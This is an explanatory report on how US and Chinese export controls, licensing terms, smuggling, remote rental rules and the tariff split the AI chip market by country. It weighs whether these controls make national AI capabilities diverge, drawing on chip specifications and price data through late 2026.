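# Could Dividing the AI Chip Market by Country Make National AI Capabilities Diverge?

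## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Developers train and run advanced AI models on specialised processors called AI chips. Since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of the most powerful ones to China, a buyer's country has increasingly affected which chips the buyer can get. The claim is that this division of the market makes national AI capabilities diverge, because countries with unrestricted access to the best chips will train larger and more capable models while countries without it fall further and further behind. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) argues that if technical trends hold and export controls hinder China more and more, the capability gap between the two leading countries, the United States and China, "should widen". Egan expects the advantage to reinforce itself,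 because a country with more compute (computing power available for AI) can also run more of the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and making or using one mostly involves multiplying and adding them. An AI chip, or accelerator, does a huge number of these calculations at the same time. Examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with numbers quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips,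 and three companies make most of the HBM. Egan argues that such a narrow supply chain makes compute much easier for governments to control than algorithms or know-how.

In training, chips run a model on data, measure its errors, adjust its numbers slightly and repeat. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests or do work. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, explains that arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory delivers numbers to the processor. The difference comes from how a language model produces text. First, in a stage called prefill, the chip processes the whole request together, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For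 each token, it has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again, but it does only a few simple calculations with each.

Frontier training also needs many chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. A single H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, would need some 8,000 years to do that at its peak speed. Developers therefore spread the work over tens of thousands of chips, whereas a decade ago a handful was enough (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Each chip computes corrections to the model from its own portion of the work. The chips must combine these corrections before the next step can begin, so a slow connection delays all of them.

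Connections between chips are always slower than those inside a chip. In a group of eight Nvidia B200s, the memory delivers a combined 64 terabytes a second, while the links between the chips carry 14.4, according to *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk. A developer with weak chips needs more of them for the same run, so it sends more data through the slowest part of the system.

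### What an H100-equivalent counts

Every country with a large AI industry owns a mixture of old and new chips, so a simple count is of little use. Researchers convert the mixture into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines the unit by peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip's H100e value is its speed on this measure divided by that of an H100, so a B200 is about 2.5 H100e. Anyone can calculate the value from published specifications, and it reflects processing speed, which is usually what limits training. It does not account for memory, the links between chips or software.

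Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Together, those chips are equivalent to only about 224,000 H100e.

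The ranking can reverse for inference. The H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), and its memory is faster (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.4). ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* puts its peak token output 20% above the H100's. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, had reported an advantage of that size before the chip went into mass production. The figure applies to particular workloads. In prefill, where arithmetic is the constraint, the H20 should do much worse than the H100 because it has less than a sixth of the arithmetic speed. Even so, a country with 1.5 million H20s can serve far more users than its H100e total suggests. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, but IFP cites Nvidia figures that give it up to twice the inference output, thanks to better memory. Epoch AI now publishes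 a separate index for inference, which Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, bases on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

Comparing chips by 8-bit performance also leaves out the ability of newer chips to calculate with 4-bit numbers. According to IFP, Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, but as of December 2025 IFP had found no evidence that developers were using 4-bit arithmetic at scale. Software is harder to quantify. IFP describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, and reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the authorities required it to work with Huawei.

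ChinaTalk illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, which each own computing power equal to that of 2 million H100 chips (2 million H100e). Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 from the newest generations that are tightly linked in a few data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, of which perhaps 50,000 are frontier chips (the most powerful generation on sale), spread across several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models and that more chips would not help Huaweiopolis.

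This is too strong as a general rule. IFP calculates that Chinese developers could use H200s to match the training clusters of American ones for about 50% more money, so a moderately weaker chip can make training more expensive without preventing it. ChinaTalk also expects Huaweiopolis to be slow at inference, which is odd for a country whose stock consists largely of H20s and similar chips. The point about concentration has better support from real data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's flagship site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. A national total in H100e does not show how much of the stock a developer could use for one training run.

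### Four ways to divide the market

In a segmented market, buyers in different countries face different quantities, versions, prices or conditions for the same kind of chip.

The most direct way to divide the market is to limit how many chips a country can import. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that capped compute exports to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded it, and in May 2025 announced a deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

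Sellers can also offer some buyers a weaker version of a chip. To comply with the October 2022 export controls, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips. For the H20, it reduced the arithmetic speed but kept the memory. The specifications a regulator chooses to measure therefore affect both the kind and the amount of work a buyer can do with the chip. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that banning inference chips departs from the narrower aim of the earlier controls by shifting the focus towards limiting AI deployment in China.

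Prices can also differ by destination. The US government banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, then allowed them again a few months later with a 15% export fee (discussed in Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025). Such a fee makes a sale to China less attractive than the same sale elsewhere, whether the buyer or the seller ends up paying it.

Remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network, needs separate conditions because a rule on shipments does not cover a customer who only rents chips. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The requirement had not taken effect by April 2026, when ChinaTalk described controls on remote access as "weak-to-nonexistent" and estimated that Chinese companies could access about a million H100e abroad, with a plausible range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

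### From a divided market to unequal programmes

The claim is that governments and sellers divide the chip market by country, which leaves countries with different amounts of compute. Countries therefore differ in the largest models they can train, and so in what their national AI programmes can do. A national AI programme here means all the organisations in a country that develop advanced AI, including private firms. Each step can fail even if the others hold, and the main objections are to different steps.

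A divided market does not lead to unequal compute if the chips get through anyway (leakage) or if the excluded country makes its own (domestic substitution). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute. Domestic substitution is still far from complete, as Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even partial leakage and substitution would weaken the claim. If together they close half of the difference in compute, only the remaining half can make AI capabilities diverge.

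Better methods could weaken the link between compute and model capability. Egan cites research finding that algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, is improving so quickly that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves about every eight months. A developer can reduce the compute it needs further through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Egan replies that reproducing an existing capability takes much less compute than reaching a new one, and that each advance of the frontier still takes more compute than the last. This supports the view that the leader can stay ahead, but it also implies that a follower with fewer chips can stay fairly close behind.

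The final link depends on the assumption that the country with the best model gets the most out of AI. A somewhat weaker model may be used more widely if people can download it freely, adapt it and run it cheaply. Sehgal and Harrison (2025), in *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*, an article from the investment firm Contrary, report that by October 2025 China had overtaken the United States in monthly downloads of open models. Downloads measure use only loosely, but they give some reason to doubt that ranking countries by their best models also ranks their national programmes.

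Many countries can buy the chips but train no frontier models. The claim therefore cannot fully explain why programmes differ, though it could still be true, since access to chips may be necessary without being sufficient.

### Constant gaps and growing gaps

Divergence means a capability gap that grows over time, so a country can stay behind indefinitely without diverging. Suppose the largest training run in the leading country grows fivefold each year, which is about the rate Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020, and a second country starts with runs one fifth as large. If the second country's runs also grow fivefold each year, the ratio stays at five and the country stays exactly one year behind. If they grow only threefold, then after three years the ratio is about 23 and the delay is almost two years. A one-off loss of chips produces the first pattern, and a lasting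 slowdown in the growth of a country's compute produces the second. Evidence that China has fewer chips than the United States, or that its models are some months behind, is therefore evidence of a gap, but it takes a series of measurements to show that the gap is growing.

Divergence can be measured in several ways. One is to compare an input, training compute, which is the number of operations used to train a model. Another is to compare results by capability lag, the time it takes one country's best model to match the level another country's best model had reached. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1's release, so the lag by that comparison was about four months. Because the lag depends on efficiency and distillation as well as chips, it can stay short while the difference in training compute widens.

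The remaining measure is the capacity to run models at scale. DeepSeek had nearly caught up in capability, but soon after releasing R1 it restricted access for developers who wanted to build on its models, probably because it was short of computing capacity, according to Sehgal and Harrison. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that the price of access to frontier capabilities will rise where such capacity is scarce. Inference also helps improve the models, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes it as now central to training and fine-tuning. Inference capacity is growing faster than H100e totals suggest. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that world capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A country with little access to the newest chips could therefore keep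 its capability lag to a few months and still fall further behind each year in the number of agents it can run.

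## Which countries can buy which AI chips?

In December 2026, a company in Japan or Germany can buy as many frontier chips as it can afford and Nvidia can deliver, while a company in China can at best apply to buy an older generation. The difference is mostly due to American rules. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over exports from the United States and over AI chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a seller needs its permission to ship a chip from a Taiwanese factory to Shanghai.

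Exporters that need US permission to sell AI chips abroad apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. BIS reviews applications for some buyers case by case. For others it applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. The strictest terms apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea.

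| Buyer | Terms for advanced AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company in the United States or most allied countries | No licence |
| Company in a country on BIS's older lists of concern, which have long included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Licence |
| Company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States |
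| Company in China or Macau | Licence: case-by-case review up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, presumption of denial above it |
| Company in another arms-embargoed country | Licence: presumption of denial or a stricter policy |
| Chinese-headquartered company outside China | Licence: presumption of denial, even for an H200 |

The terms depend on a buyer's headquarters as well as its address, which matters to the many Chinese companies that operate abroad.

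### Chips made to fit the rules

When BIS first restricted AI chips, on 7 October 2022, it defined them by two measurements rather than by product name. The first was arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. The second was the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Exporting a chip to China required a licence only if the chip reached both 4,800 on the first measure and 600 gigabytes per second on the other. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, scored 4,992 and exactly 600.

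A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering one figure. Nvidia lowered the data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second in the A800 and H800, its versions for China. The H800's arithmetic score is more than three times the BIS limit, yet Chinese companies could buy it without a licence for most of 2023.

BIS closed this gap a year later with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the test of the links between chips, so a chip now needed a licence if its arithmetic score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), was at least 4,800. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without such a measure, a manufacturer could have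 split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit. Slower chips now also needed a licence if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. That put it 32 points below the first of these lower limits and about 10% below the second. BIS had set no limit on memory, so Nvidia didn't need to slow down the chip's memory.

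| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,400 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
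| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | About 40,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The controls date from October 2022, but Chinese developers could legally buy chips with almost the full arithmetic speed of the H100 for another year, and an excellent inference chip for eighteen months after that. A study that looks for the effects of scarcity from the end of 2022 therefore starts too early, at least for training.

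In its 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states, to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries. From 17 November 2023, the requirement applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were.

Other export controls limit China's ability to make its own advanced chips. The October 2022 rule covered the machines that produce them, and in December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers had been importing. If these controls work, China will find it harder to replace the finished chips it can't buy.

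### The plan to ration most of the world

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to every country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries stayed under a near-ban. Each other country, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced a limit of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. One aim, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

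There were ways around the ceiling. An exception for small orders let one recipient take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Larger operators could apply for validated end user status, which came in two forms (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, while companies from other countries outside the embargo needed authorisation for specified locations. So even where the ceiling applied, an American cloud company would have found it easier than a local rival to build a large data centre.

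A country limited to 50,000 H100s could have done the arithmetic of Grok 4's training run in about two months at peak speed, or in several months at the speeds that real training reaches. But it would have had to put its whole allowance into one cluster, and the allowance would have stayed fixed while the largest training runs grew severalfold each year. If the rule had lasted, it would have been a good test of whether rationing makes capabilities diverge, because it put dozens of countries under the same limit at once.

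The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest controls, mentions protests from industry and American allies. The administration promised a replacement but produced no general one for eighteen months, relying instead on agreements with single countries, such as the United Arab Emirates. During that time, according to the guide, exporters could not be sure which parts of the abandoned rule were still valid.

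### From the H20 to the H200

Policy towards China changed direction several times in 2025. In April, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its links to other chips. The 2023 test had covered neither measurement. The administration reversed the decision in July, but sales barely recovered. Nvidia reported only about $50 million from the H20 in the quarter that ended in October.

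In December 2025 President Trump went further by saying Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. An H200 has almost seven times the arithmetic speed of an H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the formal terms on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 meets both tests, as does the MI325X made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 40,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second and fails both, so the limits in effect separate one generation of chips from the next.

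The conditions limit quantity as well as quality. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped of it to customers in the United States, and exports must not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The buyer must screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access, and the application must list remote users with links to China or seven other jurisdictions. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which rules out new products made only for China, as the H800 and H20 were. The volume limit may tighten over time, because American customers who move to newer chips will stop adding to the total from which BIS calculates China's share.

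For a while, the US licensed large sales of AI chips to China. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), documents from the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. This was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips in the applications. Tencent could receive 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of military ties. If every approved chip were an H200, the total would be 879,000 H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

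Far fewer chips arrived than the US had licensed. In July 2026 the US government described shipments as trivial, though one quarter of substantial sales followed. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third fiscal quarter. At an assumed $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is 60,000 to 120,000 chips, less than a seventh of the number licensed by May. It is also about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres worldwide that quarter. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecast included no further licensed Hopper sales to China.

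Estimates of China's compute based on American licences will therefore be far too high. The H200 decision still matters, though, because a hundred thousand chips of this class would be enough for a very large training run if one developer held them all.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

American policy alone does not easily explain the shortfall. Sellers presumably had customers in mind when they applied to ship 3.4 million chips, and they had licences for 879,000. The testing and screening conditions may have slowed deliveries, but most of the gap is more likely due to the Chinese government, which had been discouraging purchases since the previous summer.

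China's objections to Nvidia's chips began with the H20. Two weeks after Washington agreed to resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that it could. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. That November, press reports said new state-funded data centres had been told to use only Chinese chips. When the United States opened the way for H200 sales, Chinese customs officers reportedly turned the chips away at first. Later in January 2026 the government reportedly let a few of the largest companies buy a limited number, with conditions.

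Beijing has published little about its limits on buying American chips, so the exact rules are uncertain and may have changed more often than outsiders know. Its motives are clearer. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve, and a developer that can get H200s has little reason to put up with the faults of Huawei's software. Beijing also has reason to avoid relying on American supply if it expects Washington to change its policy again. But Chinese developers need compute now. Beijing seems to be compromising by letting the leading companies import some chips while reserving state-funded data centres for domestic ones.

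Which government keeps H200s out of China affects how likely national AI capabilities are to diverge. The market is divided, and Chinese companies have less compute, whether Washington refuses the licence or Beijing blocks the purchase. But if Chinese developers began to fall seriously behind, Beijing could relax its own limits, at least up to the level Washington permits. Beijing's limits are therefore less likely to produce a gap that grows for many years.

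### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this option to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed that view in 2014, before large language models existed.

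Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but some had come to doubt whether this requirement had survived the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had been in force all along, although genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

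An interim final rule, which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments and, unusually, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule does not ban renting as such. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

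The threshold equals the combined TPP of roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 each, or some 300 B200s. This is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single recipient import each year without a licence. A developer with 760 H100s running at peak speed would need more than ten years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training run. It could still fine-tune models, run experiments and serve a moderate number of users. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100e abroad, more than a thousand times the threshold, which gives an idea of how much existing business the rule could affect.

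One way to escape such a limit is to spread the work over many sites, so BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how data centres are added together. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists among the main provisions an exception for recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. This exception could matter because the same chips can rank videos and train language models. A supplier would need to know what its customer is running to tell the difference, and suppliers do not always know or want to know.

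The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to other countries. In a case that predates the rule, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. Johnson cites reports that an associate of the company helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

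Buyers headquartered in the United States do not need this licence, although Stan notes that they must file monthly reports to qualify for the exemption. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This revives a feature of the AI Diffusion Rule even as BIS formally repeals most of that rule. The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so an American-owned data centre there is still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

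The rule also restricts Chinese companies from having foreign factories make AI chips they designed themselves. A factory that makes advanced chips for a designer without BIS's approval must presume they are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

It is still unclear how much compute Chinese companies will lose. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. For operators with chips already in place, the main threat is therefore restrictions on buying more. That should matter much more to a company that plans to expand and needs new Nvidia chips every year than to one content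 to run its present chips until they wear out. BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster consider open to challenge.

According to Stan, the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect.

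## Do countries pay different prices for the same chips?

In late November 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, five to six times its American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). The difference had been much smaller a year earlier. Prices are less well documented than quantities, because Nvidia and its largest customers keep their contract prices private and most Chinese figures are quotes that a few anonymous traders gave journalists. There is hardly any systematic evidence on prices outside the United States and China.

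### What a restricted chip costs in China

A resale market appeared soon after the first controls. In June 2023, two vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market offered A100s for $20,000 each, which The Japan Times (2023) described as double the usual price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. The premium varies widely across the deals it lists. About 2,000 chips originally worth about $50 million sold for $103 million in one deal, while 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million in another, a premium of 28%. According to 3DTested, the Financial Times found servers with eight B200s selling for about 50% more than in the United States in mid-2025.

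The change in the premium is easiest to track for the B300, because journalists have reported its price several times. In late 2025 a server cost about 4 million yuan. By April 2026 it cost about 7 million, according to four industry sources who spoke to Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters, and TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* later gave a price above 8 million. The size of the premium also depends on the American price, which is uncertain too. The Next Web (2026) puts it at around $550,000 and Tom's Hardware at nearly $400,000, perhaps because they are referring to different configurations or sellers.

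| Date | B300 server in China | Ratio to a US price of $550,000 | Ratio to a US price of $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $590,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | About $1.1 million | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | 8.5 |

The last figure is the top of a range, so it exaggerates the jump since June, but the direction is clear whichever American price is used. Pan and colleagues attribute the spring increase to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. In early November Nvidia was also pressing the cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers from abroad. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers and a black-market price of $2.8 million. That price is for a "rack", which may not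 be quite the same product.

Old chips have also become more expensive. Servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Computer hardware normally loses value with age, so buyers must have been short of alternatives.

These are prices for the last few chips a buyer can find. Chinese companies obtained most of their compute in other ways, so multiplying China's whole chip bill by five would be a mistake.

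### What it costs to rent one

Rental prices should be a better guide than purchase prices, since most developers care about the cost of an hour's computing rather than who owns the machine. For a time, renting was cheaper in China than in the United States. During the Biden administration, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, chips that the United States had banned from sale to China, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by GZERO Media.

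That discount has since disappeared. Tom's Hardware cites a 2026 Financial Times survey that found rental rates inside China now match or exceed American ones, and links the earlier discount to plentiful smuggled chips. However, these comparisons cover only two points in time, and no reliable public series tracks rental rates by country.

Liquid Compute, a New York startup that says it tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, publishes an index that gives a single rental price for the B300, with no national breakdown. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), an hour on one chip cost $4.55 in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on 24 November. The rental price rose 58% over the year. The price of a B300 server in China rose more than fivefold over roughly the same period, so most of the increase in China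 must have Chinese causes.

In November the two markets moved in opposite directions. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after BIS restricted remote access for Chinese companies, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers. Asian data centres also tried to rent their spare capacity to Americans. This is expected when a rule splits a market, because chips that can no longer serve Chinese customers add to the supply for everyone else.

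Rental prices have fallen only 7%, though, and Liquid Compute's chief executive says the fall began in October, before BIS announced the rule. There is no general glut either, since new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

Renting a server with eight B300s around the clock would cost about $500,000 a year at $7.19 per chip per hour. A buyer who pays $3.4 million for one in Shenzhen is spending the equivalent of nearly seven years' rent, probably longer than the chips will stay competitive. Few companies would do this if they could rent freely abroad. Either the buyers can't, or they need the server in China for some other reason, or few of them pay the top price.

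### The 25% charge and the American tariff

President Trump made a 25% charge a condition of allowing H200 sales to China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the charge as a tariff on imports. The seller brings the chips from a factory in Taiwan to the United States, where the licence conditions require them to be tested anyway. It pays 25% of their import value and then ships them to China.

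The tariff's legal basis is a presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The tariff applies to a narrow set of advanced chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the accountancy firm EY (2026) notes that the proclamation rules out such refunds, which would otherwise leave the tariff raising almost nothing.

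Whoever pays the duty at customs does not necessarily bear its cost. Suppose Nvidia's price for an H200 is $30,000 before the duty. It can add the $7,500 duty and charge the Chinese customer $37,500, or it can keep the price at $30,000 and receive less. Chinese customers probably bear most of the duty, because an extra 25% is small compared with what they would pay on the black market. But the H200 is an old product and demand for it elsewhere is weakening, so Nvidia may have had to absorb some of the duty. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in one quarter of 2026, on which the duty would be roughly $600 million.

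Other conditions may have burdened buyers more than the duty did. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked enough electricity to run them.

American buyers pay almost none of this tariff. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists exemptions for chips that go into US data centres or come in for repair, and Thompson Hine, another law firm, adds research, startups, the public sector and most consumer and industrial uses. In the first half of 2026, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country largely untaxed (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A German company should avoid the duty too, because its chips can travel directly from Asia. The tariff therefore makes prices differ by destination, with buyers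 in China paying more.

This could change, because the proclamation allows for a second, broader phase, and a review that might end the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July. The government had still not published the review in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). CCIA, a technology trade association, opposes extending the tariff to data centres and estimates that doing so would cost about $180 billion a year (*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers*, 2026). Even if the true cost were half that, American developers would pay noticeably more for chips than their competitors in Japan or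 the Gulf.

### Subsidies that push prices down

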